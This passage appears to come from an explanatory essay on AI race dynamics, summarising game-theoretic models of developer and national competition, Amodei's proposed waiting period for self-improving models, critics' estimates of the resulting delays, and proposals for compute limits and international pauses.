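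*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about a race between countries. Suppose winning is worth V, ruin is a loss of D, and a deployment is safe with probability p. In a simplified version of the argument, a country that deploys first expects pV − (1 − p)D. If it waits while its rival deploys, it expects −(1 − p)D. The expected loss from ruin is the same in both cases, so the country deploys however large D is. Tan also concludes that smaller disasters would not deter the racers, because the winner would still take everything.

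This reasoning fails if waiting can influence the rival. Suppose that ruin is 100 times as bad as winning is good, and that deployment is 90% safe. Waiting is then better if it gives more than a 9% chance that the rival will wait too. Tan's view and the two models by Fudenberg and Koh differ largely on this chance. Recent events give limited support to the more hopeful view. After the agents' attack, Amodei called for slower progress, and the heads of several rival companies supported the idea, though supporting it is much easier than slowing down.

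Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much racing increases the risk of catastrophe. Three competing developers take 18 months to make the same progress as in the risk-ceiling model, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4%. If only one developer follows the slower rule, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets much less protection. These figures share the risk-ceiling model's assumptions, including productive safety research. The more robust result is that restraint achieves much more when it binds every developer.

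Most existing agreements don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

Competition between countries also limits how long the leader can pause on its own. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a country that is six months behind the leader and gets most of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because it has less and less to copy as it closes the gap. The leader can therefore pause for some time, but not for years.

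A joint pause becomes more fragile over time because computing power keeps growing, which lets a country that secretly restarts catch up faster. After two years, catching up takes less than six months instead of twelve. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain a pause for about 19 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, while doubling it rules out a pause from the start. Even 32 months is much shorter than the five-year pause the AI Futures Project has proposed.

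### Waiting periods and stronger proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) contains the most specific proposal from the head of a leading developer. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants a law that limits how fast AI can improve itself. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The proposal also includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees.

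Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 employees to safety work.

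Critics have estimated how much time these measures would gain. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same AI Futures Project model of AI progress as Lifland, so their figures are not an independent check.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
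|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The wait applies to each new model, so the delays add up. But the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Lifland expects the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this may be a slight underestimate.

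None of these figures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. If research removes a tenth of the remaining danger every three months, as in the invented example, a delay of 126 days removes about 14% of the danger, one year removes 34% and two years remove 57%. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, a short delay is still clearly worthwhile in the example, but it provides only a small part of the benefit of the best delay.

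A waiting period could also backfire if it applied only in the leading country. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, requiring the leading country's developers to use older models for their research reduces that country's risk but raises the world's. The requirement slows the leader most in the late stages, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. Amodei's proposal is a mild rule of this type. He also wants talks with China and continued limits on its access to advanced chips. In Gan's model, holding back the follower's own research gives the leader more time.

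The AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on the computing power that companies devote to AI research, rather than rules that block a model once it reaches a certain capability without adequate safety. Regulators could enforce such a limit even if nobody knows where the danger begins, because they would have to measure how companies use their chips rather than detect that a model has become dangerous.

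The group also goes much further than Amodei. It wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, development would resume, but as slowly as possible without falling behind. A New York State Assembly (2026) letter proposes something between these positions, with the leading developers negotiating a common pace immediately, subject to independent verification, and not waiting for governments.

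Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He advises stopping the car, since a slower car will still go over. This is correct if the catastrophe threshold is fixed and developers learn nothing as they approach it. Slowing down helps only if people are learning where the threshold is, or can make it safe to cross before AI development reaches it. When several developers are racing, one that stops also needs some way to get the others to slow down or stop.
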